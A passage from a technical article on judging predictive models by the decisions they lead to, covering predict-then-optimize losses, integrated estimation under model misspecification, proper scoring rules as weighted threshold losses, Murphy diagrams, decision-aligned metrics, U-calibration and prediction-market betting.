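| **Mean squared error** | | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| **Average extra cost of the chosen route** | | 0.12 | 0 |

The very high cost at $x = 0$ pulls up the left end of the least-squares line, so at $x = 2$ and $x = 4$ the line is above 1 and the driver takes the fixed route although the other is cheaper. The flatter line is badly wrong at $x = 0$, where it predicts 1.2 instead of 4, but 1.2 is still more than 1, so the driver makes the right choice.

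More data is most useful where errors matter to the decision. In Liu's example, observations with $x$ above 4 improve the fit, but the right route there is already clear. Observations with $x$ near 1 help to locate the point where the best route changes. Once the plausible range for the average cost at some $x$ lies entirely on one side of 1, more data at that $x$ can't change the route. Liu also imagines adding 5 to the cost wherever $x$ is below 1. Standard measures of the difference between two datasets would show a large change, but the driver should take the same routes as before.

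### A loss for plans

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed scoring a prediction by the plan it leads to. If $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted costs, $c$ the list of actual costs, and $w^*(\cdot)$ the plan that is cheapest for a given list, their loss is

$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Decision loss is the actual cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the plan that turned out to be best. If a navigation app sends a driver along a road that takes 40 minutes when another would have taken 30, the loss is 10 minutes, whatever travel times the app predicted. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the misclassification count is a simple special case of this loss. An analyst can use decision loss to fit new models and to compare finished ones on held-out data.

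The loss is regret with hindsight, so even perfect knowledge of the averages doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose the uncertain route costs either 0 or 1.6 with equal probability. Its average of 0.8 makes it the better choice, but half the time its cost is 0.6 higher than the fixed route's, for an average loss of 0.3. Taking the fixed route gives an average loss of 0.5. The difference, 0.2, equals the gap between the two routes' average costs. Liu proves that this holds for all linear objectives, so hindsight loss ranks predictors in the same order as the average costs of their plans.

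Liu also explains that this loss is zero if every predicted cost is exactly right and small if the predictions are nearly right. For example, if an app's predicted time for each whole route is within 5 minutes of the actual time, the route it recommends can be at most 10 minutes slower than the best one. But very inaccurate predictions can also cause no loss. If every predicted time were double the actual time, the app would still recommend the fastest route.

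Very accurate predictions are therefore safe for planning. Problems arise at moderate levels of accuracy, when all the available models make sizeable errors and the analyst has to choose which errors to accept.

### Fitting for accuracy or for the decision

An analyst can fit a model for a planner in two ways. **Estimate-then-optimise** means fitting the model by an ordinary statistical criterion, such as squared error or likelihood, and giving the result to the planner. **Decision-focused learning** means choosing the model whose predictions would have led to the lowest decision loss on the training data. When the model is a probability distribution with unknown parameters, statisticians call the second approach integrated estimation.

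Choosing the parameters that lead to the best decisions does not always improve decisions. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship.

Suppose the shop wrongly assumes that the standard deviation of demand is 5, when it is really 20, and estimates only the mean. With enough records, ordinary estimation gets the mean right. The shop then adds a safety margin of 4 units, orders 104 and pays 34.5 a day, which is 6.5 more than necessary. More data won't help. Integrated estimation finds the value of the "mean" that would have minimized the cost of past orders, which is about 113. This overstates mean demand, but adding the margin of 4 gives the right order of 117. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe their method as making "better" wrong predictions, and the estimate of 113 is an example of one.

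Now suppose the shop assumes the correct standard deviation of 20. Both methods lead to an order of 117 in the long run, but ordinary estimation needs fewer records to get close. It sets the order from the average of all past demands. Integrated estimation in effect uses the 80% quantile of past demands, which has about twice the variance of the average from sample to sample. With 50 days of records, average regret is about 0.3 a day under ordinary estimation and 0.6 under integrated estimation.

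In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove that both patterns hold for a broad class of problems with smooth, nonlinear expected costs, including constrained problems and problems in which the decision depends on observed features.

- If the model is misspecified, the regret of each method settles at some level as the data grow, and the level for integrated estimation is never higher than the level for ordinary estimation.
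- If the model is right and data are ample, ordinary estimation has stochastically smaller regret. This means that for any amount of regret, the chance of exceeding it is no higher with ordinary estimation than with integrated estimation.

Stochastically smaller regret is a stronger property than lower average regret, because it means that regret is no more likely to exceed any given level. A manager who cares mostly about avoiding disasters and one who cares about typical days would therefore both prefer ordinary estimation in this case.

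The proof of the result for correct models uses the classical fact that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability model. Near the best decision, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the estimated parameters, so no such estimator can lead to a lower average regret either. Accuracy is a good guide here because it means accuracy in estimating the parameters of a correct model.

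Elmachtoub and colleagues compare a third method, sample average approximation, which uses no model of demand and picks the order that would have cost the least on past data. It does worst of the three when the other methods' demand model is right, because it ignores useful information, and best when that model is wrong. It has no direct equivalent when decisions depend on features such as the weather, because without some restriction the analyst could assign the perfect order to every past day and learn nothing about what to order the next day.

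The theorems describe large samples, but simulations with as few as 10 to 50 observations showed the same ordering. In one simulation, a seller stocks five products whose demands all have a standard deviation of 1, and being a unit short costs five times as much as having one left over. The misspecified model assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With enough data, ordinary estimation gets all five means right, but it leads the seller to order about 7.8 units of the first product, when the best order is about 4.0. Integrated estimation has only one parameter to adjust for all five products, so it can reduce the harm but not remove it.

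### How wrong does the model have to be?

No model of real demand is exactly right, so a strict reading of the 2023 theorems would always favour integrated estimation, given enough data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, point out that this reading is too crude, because the preferred method switches abruptly as soon as the model is wrong by any amount, however tiny. They therefore studied how regret depends on both the size of the misspecification and the number of observations, $n$. Regret has three main parts:

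$$\text{regret} \approx A + \frac{B}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{C}{n}$$

$A$ is the regret that would remain with unlimited data. $B$ and $C$ vary randomly with the sample. Integrated estimation never has a larger $A$ than ordinary estimation, and its $B$ is zero. Either method can have the smaller $C$, but ordinary estimation does when the model is right or nearly right.

The stock example shows why $B$ disappears. At the best order of 117, the cost curve is flat, so ordering one unit too many or too few makes almost no difference. A shop that assumes a standard deviation of 5 and uses ordinary estimation orders 104, where the curve still slopes and each extra unit saves about 1.1 a day. Random errors in the estimated mean therefore raise or lower the shop's costs in proportion to their size.

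The balance between the three parts looks like this for the shop:

| Method and assumed standard deviation (the true value is 20) | Average regret with 50 days of records | Average regret with 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimation, 20 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary estimation, 18 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary estimation, 5 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Integrated estimation, any value | about 0.6 | about 0.06 |

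With 50 days of records, ordinary estimation is better as long as the assumed standard deviation is within about 3 of the truth. With 500 days, it has to be within about 1. As the shop collects more data, a smaller error in the assumed standard deviation is enough to make integrated estimation the better choice.

Ordinary estimation saves the shop only about 0.3 a day when the model is right, but costs it more than 6 a day when the model is badly wrong. Elmachtoub and colleagues, writing more generally, describe any advantage of ordinary estimation under misspecification as relatively minor. But they find that when the model is only slightly wrong, ordinary estimation is less likely to produce extremely large regrets, which could matter to a cautious manager.

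Improving the model is often better than using either method. If the shop estimated both the mean and the standard deviation from its records, instead of assuming a standard deviation, its average regret after 50 days would be about 0.4. But the 2023 paper warns that in problems with many variables, a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate reliably from the data, and a small, wrong model may then lead to better decisions.

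The same trade-off appears in route planning and other problems with linear objectives. In *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, Wan and Liu (2026) cite a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that models trained on squared error can learn faster than those trained with decision-focused methods when the model is correctly specified. Wan and Liu take this to suggest that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified.

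### Why training on decision loss is hard

Most modern models learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Squared error suits this method because a slightly better prediction always has a slightly lower squared error. The shop's cost also suits it, because moving the order one unit closer to demand always saves 1 or 4.

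The loss for routes doesn't work for gradient-based training. If an app predicts 40 minutes for one road and 30 for another, changing the 40 to 39.9 leaves the driver on the same road, so the loss stays the same. It changes only when the two predictions cross, and then it jumps. As Wan and Liu explain, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust the predictions, even when the current route is bad.

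Elmachtoub and Grigas dealt with this by replacing their loss with a smoother one, called SPO+, that is never lower than the original. It is also convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They proved that, with full knowledge of the distribution of costs, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss, provided that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Travel times often aren't symmetric, since a journey that usually takes 40 minutes can take an hour longer but not an hour less, so the guarantee often doesn't cover them.

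In their simulated shortest-path problems, the advantage of SPO+ over ordinary methods generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even led to better routes than a random forest, a much more flexible method that averages many decision trees.

The other obstacle is computing time. Measuring the decision loss from a prediction requires solving the planning problem, and most decision-focused methods solve it again for every training case at every step. This is quick for two routes but very slow for a fleet of lorries with hundreds of deliveries.

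*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) compares methods that solve the planning problem at every step with a new one that solves it only occasionally. On the larger of its matching and knapsack problems (a knapsack problem asks which items to choose within a budget), one of the slower methods reached the lowest regret. Its lead was modest, and it took roughly 100 times as long as the new method took to get close to its own best result.

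Wan and Liu avoid solving the planning problem during training altogether. They start from two features of the decision loss for linear objectives: multiplying all the predicted costs by the same number doesn't change the plan, and multiplying all the actual costs by some number multiplies the loss by it. So they fit the model to the relative sizes of the costs and give more weight to cases in which the costs are large:

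$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat{c}, c) = \lVert c \rVert \cdot \left\lVert \hat{c} - \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert c \rVert$ is the overall size of the list of costs. The loss is still a squared error, but adapted to the decision. In Wan and Liu's experiments, it led to decisions about as good as those from the leading methods and cut training time by orders of magnitude.

### How much it helps in practice

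Most tests of these methods use artificial data, in which the researchers decide how wrong the model will be. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) includes one of the few tests on real data. The task is to choose which building projects to invest in, given their known construction costs, their predicted sale prices, and a budget equal to 40% of the total cost. The data cover 372 properties. The measure is normalised regret, the value lost through a poor selection as a percentage of the best achievable value.

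| Method | Normalised regret, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| PEAR (the paper's own method) | 0.51% ± 0.57 |
| PFYL | 0.70% ± 0.80 |
| DBB | 12.20% ± 10.05 |

All three methods are decision-focused. A model fitted by squared error did worse than the leading methods, but its regret was at most 2.12%, far below DBB's. The choice of decision-focused method therefore mattered more than the choice between decision-focused learning and squared error. The difference between PEAR and PFYL could easily be due to chance, because there were five runs and their results varied so much.

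Other experiments confirm that prediction error and decision loss can rank models differently. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) studies planners who choose cautious plans to allow for prediction errors. It compares training a model for such a planner using the cautious plans with training it using ordinary plans. In simulated transport problems, the model trained using ordinary plans had the lower prediction error, but its decision loss was no better and sometimes worse. Training on decision loss is therefore most useful when the loss reflects how the planner will actually decide.

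Some researchers combine the two aims. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses the gradients of both prediction error and decision loss during training, and finds that this helps in knapsack problems. Its method had the lowest regret in four of five settings. The paper also notes that accurate predictions lead more directly to good decisions in its investment-portfolio problem, so the two aims conflict less there.

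Decision-focused learning also needs information that squared error doesn't. To calculate a plan's loss, the analyst has to know how the alternatives would have turned out, but a driver who took one road usually doesn't know how long the other would have taken. Liu lists such partly observed outcomes among the main difficulties.

The analyst must also know the decision in advance. In the two-route table, the flatter line led to the right choice every time because the fixed route cost 1. If a toll raises that cost to 1.5, a driver using the flatter line will always take the uncertain route, including at $x = 0$, where it costs 4. The flatter line is then worse, with an average loss of 0.5 compared with 0.14 for the least-squares line, although the uncertain route and both lines' predictions are unchanged.

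## Scoring a forecast whose users have different costs

The toll changed which line was better for the driver, so an analyst who didn't know about it could have chosen the wrong one. People who publish forecasts usually lack this kind of information about their users. A weather service that announces a 15% chance of frost has road managers, fruit growers and gardeners among its users, each with a different threshold for acting. The service knows few of those thresholds but still has to choose which of its models to use.

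### A proper score is an average of decision losses

Take a user with threshold $t$, and choose units so that a false alarm costs $t$ and a missed frost costs $1-t$. This keeps the ratio of costs that the threshold implies and makes the two costs add up to 1. The user takes precautions when the forecast $p$ is at least $t$, so the loss is

$$L_t(p,y)=\begin{cases} t & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p\ge t \quad \text{(false alarm)}\\ 1-t & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p<t \quad \text{(missed frost)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

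This loss is a proper score, because no user can expect to do better by acting on a number other than the true probability. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, show that the same holds for a user with any number of possible actions. Averaging the losses of many users also gives a proper score, since the true probability is best for each of them.

The converse is less obvious. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no outcome is a weighted average of these losses:

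$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 L_t(p,y)\,w(t)\,dt$$

The nonnegative weight $w(t)$ is the importance the score gives to users with threshold $t$. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and, in its most general form, Schervish (1989). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple waves.

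The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. Suppose the forecast is 30% and there is no frost. Everyone with a threshold below 30% took needless precautions, and their losses add up to $\int_0^{0.3} 2t\,dt = 0.09$, which is $0.3^2$, the Brier score. If there is a frost, everyone with a threshold above 30% was unprotected, and their losses add up to $\int_{0.3}^1 2(1-t)\,dt = 0.49$, or $0.7^2$.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the usual criterion for fitting a probability model to yes/no data, and its weights are very different:

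| Score | Weight $w(t)$ | At $t$ = 1% | At $t$ = 5% | At $t$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log loss | $1/(t(1-t))$ | 101 | 21 | 4 |
| Misclassification rate | all at $t=\tfrac12$ | 0 | 0 | all |

Log loss gives far more weight than the Brier score to users with extreme thresholds, for whom one kind of mistake does almost no harm. Boosting, a method that combines many simple models, minimizes a loss that favors these users even more, weighting each threshold $t$ in proportion to $(t(1-t))^{-3/2}$. Buja and colleagues think that boosting works well despite this loss function, not because of it.

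An analyst who knows roughly where the users' thresholds lie can design a score with most of its weight there, which Buja and colleagues call tailoring. They expect it to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, that are likely to get the probabilities wrong somewhere, and less with flexible models. Decision-focused learning is also most useful when the model is misspecified. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) applies tailoring to medicine, where users' thresholds are often low. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead keeps the costs fixed and averages over populations in which the disease is more or less common.

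The result is also useful in testing. The only thing about a forecast that affects a user's loss is whether it is above the user's threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate a model's Brier score or log loss without seeing its probabilities, by checking only whether each one is above a chosen threshold.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that squared error for quantities has a similar structure. In the driver example, let $x$ be the predicted cost of the uncertain route, $y$ its actual cost and $\theta$ the cost of the fixed route. The driver takes the worse route only if $\theta$ lies between $x$ and $y$, and then loses $|y-\theta|$. Adding up this loss over every possible $\theta$ gives $\tfrac12(y-x)^2$, half the squared error. Squared error is therefore a sensible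 choice when the analyst has no idea what the fixed route will cost, but a poor one when the analyst knows that it will cost between 1 and 1.5.

### Two forecasters who swap places

Suppose frost occurs on 50 of 100 spring nights. A confident forecaster gives a frost probability of either 1% or 99% each night, choosing 99% on 80% of frosty nights and 1% on 80% of frost-free nights. A cautious forecaster gives 50% every night. A fruit grower can heat her orchard to protect the blossom. Leaving it unheated on a frosty night is 19 times as bad for her as heating it on a frost-free night, so her threshold for heating is a frost probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

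With the cautious forecasts, the grower heats the orchard every night. The heating is unnecessary on 50 nights, so her loss is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. With the confident forecasts, she makes only 20 mistakes, but on 10 of those nights frost hits unprotected blossom. On the other 10 she heats unnecessarily, so her total loss is 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 10.

| Average per night | Confident forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
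|---|---|---|
| Brier score | **0.196** | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.929 | **0.693** |
| Grower's loss (5% threshold) | 0.100 | **0.025** |
| Loss at a 50% threshold | **0.100** | 0.250 |

The confident forecaster has the better Brier score but causes the grower four times as much loss as the other forecaster. The other forecaster has the better log loss, which matches the grower's ranking, but log loss would mislead someone with a threshold of 50%. The road manager, whose threshold is 20%, would lose 0.1 a night with either forecaster.

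The example adapts one by Kleinberg and colleagues, who prove that no bounded proper score avoids the problem. For any such score, they construct forecasts that do as well on it as always announcing the event's overall frequency, but leave some user steadily worse off.

Disagreements between proper scores also occur outside constructed examples. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls them "not uncommon" and says there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to the others. According to *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019), rankings can depend on the score when each forecaster has information the other lacks, when their models are wrong, or when the test sample is finite. At least one of these conditions holds in almost any real comparison.

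### When no weights are needed

The confident forecaster's mistake is overconfidence. Frost follows 20% of the 1% forecasts and 80% of the 99% forecasts. If someone replaces those two numbers with 20% and 80%, the average losses become:

| Threshold | Confident | Cautious | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
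| 50% | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The corrected forecasts are at least as good as the other two at every threshold, including those not in the table. They therefore do at least as well on every proper score, however it weights the thresholds. Their Brier score is 0.160 and their log loss is 0.500. Because they **dominate** the other two in this way, the evaluator can choose them without knowing the users' costs.

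Ehm and colleagues propose checking for dominance with a **Murphy diagram**, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. The area under each curve is half that forecaster's Brier score. Meteorologists have drawn similar diagrams since the 1950s. The name honours Allan Murphy, who compared several versions in 1977. A decision curve shows the same comparison on a different scale, so two models' decision curves cross at the same thresholds as their Murphy curves.

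In one example, Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts of whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, over 186 quarters. One came from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a statistical model based on interest rates. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only at low thresholds. The survey's advantage isn't surprising, because the forecasters had news from the quarter itself and the model didn't.

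In theory, one forecaster dominates another when the first knows everything the second knows and makes ideal use of it. Few real forecasters meet that condition. Ehm and colleagues also examined ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 events, in artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs showed dominance. One forecaster did best over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some threshold.

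Murphy diagrams also work only for problems with a simple structure. With three or more possible outcomes, such as rain, snow or neither, no comparably simple family of decisions generates all the proper scores, so a single curve can't show whether one forecast is better for every user.

### Choosing the weights openly

If the curves cross, any single ranking depends on weights. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that researchers should choose these weights deliberately instead of accepting those implied by a standard score.

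They call a metric **decision-aligned** with a family of decisions if it always ranks forecasts in the same order as their average loss over that family, for some fixed set of weights. Let $M(f)$ be the metric's value for a set of forecasts $f$, with lower values better. Let $\theta$ describe the user's decision (for example, by its threshold), let $L_\theta(f)$ be the loss, and let $\pi(\theta)$ be the weight. The definition requires that, for any given outcomes,

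$$h(M(f)) = \int L_\theta(f)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $h$ is a strictly increasing function. The metric doesn't have to equal the average loss, but a lower value must always mean a lower average loss, and equal values must mean equal losses.

The mixture result implies that the Brier score, log loss and the misclassification rate are all decision-aligned for yes/no decisions, but Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind these scores "pathological". Log loss puts unbounded weight on users who hardly need a forecast, the misclassification rate counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. "Pathological" seems too strong for the Brier score, since equal weights are a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about the users. But in medicine, for example, people usually know that a missed illness is worse than a false alarm.

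Expected calibration error, a popular measure in machine learning, isn't decision-aligned under any weights. To calculate it, the analyst groups similar forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps. How much changing one forecast affects the error therefore depends on the other forecasts in its bin, whereas a user's loss on one night doesn't depend on the forecasts for other nights.

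For example, suppose one of four nights has a frost, and all four forecasts are between 20% and 30%. On one of the frost-free nights, the forecaster raises the forecast from 24% to 28%. This can't help any user, because it can only lead to more needless precautions. But if the other three forecasts are all 24%, the change raises the average forecast from 24% to 25%, which matches the observed frequency, so the calibration error falls to zero. If the other three are all 26%, the same change increases the calibration error.

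Schneider and colleagues propose **prior-weighted utility metrics**, which are average losses under weights that the analyst states in advance. For yes/no decisions, the weights follow a Beta(2, 10) distribution, a lopsided bell curve that peaks at a threshold of 10%. Ninety percent of the weight is on thresholds from about 3%, where a miss is 29 times as bad as a false alarm, to about 36%, where it is 1.7 times as bad. They built similar metrics for choosing the few most promising cases from a long list, and for choosing whether to predict or to abstain at a fixed penalty, for example by passing the case to an expert.

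To test the metrics, they trained ten classification models on each of five datasets, and ten regression models on each of five others. They ranked the models by each metric and by the loss in simulated decisions, and repeated this on 100 different sets of test data. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if all 45 pairs of models are in the same order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five datasets' median values:

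| Decision | Proposed metric | Log loss | Brier score or squared error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Choose the top few (classification) | −0.11 to 1.00 | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.24 to 0.63 | −0.29 to 0.43 |
| Predict or abstain (regression) | 0.33 to 0.92 | −0.48 to 0.81 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
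| Choose the top few (regression) | 0.81 to 0.96 | −0.18 to 0.72 | 0.24 to 0.70 | −0.53 to 0.34 |

The comparison favours the proposed metrics, because the researchers drew the simulated users' costs from the same distributions that the metrics assume. Even so, for yes/no decisions the metrics put only about two to four more of the 45 pairs in the right order than the Brier score did. The gains were larger when a model had to decide whether to abstain, because that decision depends on the model's predicted uncertainty, which squared error ignores. For choosing the top few cases in classification, the proposed metric was close to useless on two of the five datasets.

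The researchers also tried costs that differed from those built into the metrics. When they moved the peak of the users' thresholds from 10% to 50% and then 90%, agreement fell somewhat, but the yes/no metric remained among the best. In a study of credit applications that calculated costs separately for each customer, the yes/no metric agreed best with the lender's losses, even though many customers' thresholds in one of the two datasets were far from those built into it.

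The hardest test used a Belgian wind farm that sells its electricity a day ahead. The operator bids for each hour before knowing how much power the farm will generate, and any surplus or shortfall can incur a penalty. If the forecast is too uncertain, it may be better not to bid. Schneider and colleagues trained the models on data from June to November 2024, calculated the profits for December, and resampled the days of that month 100 times.

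| Metric | Median agreement with profit (τ) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed, predict or abstain | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Proposed, choose the top few | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |

Schneider and colleagues say their metrics have the strongest and most stable positive agreement with profit. But a τ of 0.16 means only about 26 of the 45 pairs are in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Both intervals also include zero. The profits depended partly on electricity prices, which the metrics left out. One month of data from one wind farm is not enough to show that either metric would help an operator choose a model.

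Someone could also choose the stated weights to favour a particular model, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend reporting several of their metrics alongside the usual ones.

### The case for general scores

The best argument for a general score such as the Brier score is that the true probabilities are optimal for every user at once. A forecaster who gets close to them doesn't need to know anyone's costs. If the true probability is $\eta$ and the forecast is $p$, a user makes the wrong choice only if their threshold lies between the two, and the expected loss from that choice is then at most $|\eta-p|$. The expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by the average of $(\eta-p)^2$. It follows that

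$$\text{average regret of any user} \le \sqrt{\text{excess Brier score}}$$

If the excess is 0.0001, no user's average regret is above 0.01. This guarantee is useful to the fruit grower, since heating every night could cost her up to 0.05. But if the excess is 0.0025, the limit is also 0.05, so it is no use to her. As with route planning, the choice of score matters most at moderate accuracy. The forecaster can't check the excess directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

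One probability forecast can also serve many users. If the weather service issued only frost warnings, it would have to choose one threshold for everyone, and the warnings would suit either the fruit grower or the road manager. Given a probability, each can apply their own threshold. Building a separate model for each user would be expensive, and some users may not want to reveal their costs.

The economist Andrew Patton argues that whoever asks for forecasts should specify the exact loss function they will use for evaluation. Ehm and colleagues agree where this is possible, and cite Kaggle, which announces the scoring rules for its prediction contests in advance. They add that it often isn't possible: weather centres serve many different groups, costs may be unknown or confidential, and researchers developing a general method have no particular user in mind. They recommend Murphy diagrams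 for these cases.

### Guarantees for unknown users

Calibration offers unknown users a different kind of protection. Suppose a forecaster makes $T$ forecasts. For each announced probability $p$, let $n_p$ be the number of times the forecaster announces it and $m_p$ the number of those times that the event occurs. The total calibration error is

$$\text{Cal} = \sum_p |p\,n_p - m_p|$$

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a user's gains and losses on each occasion are between −1 and 1, then

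$$\text{user's total regret} \le 4 \times \text{Cal}$$

Here a user's regret is how much worse off they are than if they had acted every time on the event's overall frequency, known in hindsight. If the calibration error over 1,000 nights is 10, no such user can have a total regret of more than 40 units from trusting the forecasts. This extends the earlier point that someone with only a calibrated forecast can't do better on average than by taking it at face value.

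This is consistent with the finding that calibration error ranks forecasts badly. A low calibration error limits the harm from trusting a forecaster, but it doesn't show which of two forecasters is more helpful. For example, the cautious forecaster has a calibration error of zero.

Calibration is also a stricter requirement than users need. Suppose the cautious forecaster raises each forecast slightly on frosty nights and lowers it slightly on the others, by a different amount each time. No user is worse off, but each announced probability now occurs only once. The formula therefore compares a forecast near 50% with a frequency of 0% or 100%, and the calibration error becomes very large.

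Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define **U-calibration error** as the largest regret under any proper score with values between −1 and 1. It is low exactly when every user with bounded gains and losses has low regret. To estimate it to within a factor of two, an analyst need only check users with a single threshold, because all the other scores can be built by combining those users' losses.

U-calibration is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over $T$ forecasts grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes in advance. No method can guarantee that ordinary calibration error grows more slowly than about $T^{0.528}$. With their method, a user's expected regret per forecast shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a constant factor. Even a forecaster who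 knows the user's costs cannot guarantee a faster rate.

The comparison with the overall frequency is still a low standard, because a fruit grower who can look at the evening sky already knows more than how often frost occurs. Related work on *omnipredictors*, by Gopalan and colleagues, sets a higher standard. An omnipredictor uses information about each case to make its predictions. Users with many different loss functions can then adapt those predictions to do about as well as the best rule in a chosen set. The guarantee is weak if all the rules in that set are poor.

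More recent proposals, including those by Hu and Wu (2024) and Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), define calibration more directly in terms of decisions. Schneider and colleagues say their guarantees hold only up to some tolerance and are designed mainly for training or correcting a model. The guarantees are less useful for choosing between models. If two models each guarantee that users lose at most 0.02 per decision, we can't tell from the guarantees which is better for a user whose losses under the two differ by 0.01.

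## Turning a forecast into an action: prediction markets

The users in the last section all acted on a forecast by comparing it with a threshold. Many decisions allow more choice, and two people with the same forecast can get very different results. Betting shows this clearly because the payoffs are in money.

In a prediction market, a YES share pays $1 if an event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. If each costs $0.50, the traders as a group in effect give the event a 50% chance. Buying a YES share is profitable on average only if the true probability is above its price, so the price is the trader's decision threshold. The trader also has to choose how many shares to buy.

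### A better forecast that loses money

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, which tests language models' forecasts of events traded on the exchange Kalshi. In their example, an event has a true probability of 60% and a YES share costs $0.50. Forecaster A predicts 45% and forecaster B predicts 90%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.45 | 0.90 |
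| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2625 | 0.33 |
| Share bought | NO | YES |
| Expected profit per share | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |

A is closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the price. The Brier score averages over users with every possible threshold, but the only threshold that matters to this trader is the price.

Neither forecaster beats the market, since a forecast equal to the price would have an expected Brier score of 0.25. On a single yes/no event, a forecast that beats the price must be closer to the truth than the price is, so it lies on the same side of the price as the truth.

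The size of the bet matters too. Suppose A and B each start with $100 and bet on ten events like this one, six of which happen. If they stake $10 each time, A ends with $80 and B with $120. Now suppose they follow the **Kelly criterion**, a 1956 rule that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run if the forecast is right. Under this rule, a bettor whose forecast $p$ is above the price $q$ stakes a fraction $(p-q)/(1-q)$ of their wealth on YES. B stakes 80% of her wealth each time and ends with about $5. A stakes 10% on NO each time and ends with about $78. Someone who knew the true probability would stake 20% on YES each time and end with about $122.

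Real forecasters show similar gaps between score and profit. Yang and colleagues tested 23 language models on 1,367 events, with a simulated trader who put $1 on every market. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error, but the trader who followed GPT-5 got back only 94 cents per dollar. *The Losing Winner*, a workshop paper on Bitcoin trading, trained a small language model to classify the next day's market as rising, falling or flat. Training improved the model's accuracy but lowered its simulated return, because the reward did not depend on how far prices moved.

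A model can also make money without being more accurate than its rivals. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, showed this using simulations and data from three sports. They conclude that returns measure profitability and are not a valid measure of accuracy.

Forecasters sometimes rank the same by accuracy as by trading profit. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. In the national race and the battleground states, exchanges ranked first, bookmakers second and poll-based models last on both Brier score and trading profit.

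### Matching the bet to the score

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, looked for a betting rule that turns any advantage in score into an expected profit. One of their examples has three possible outcomes, each with its own share:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
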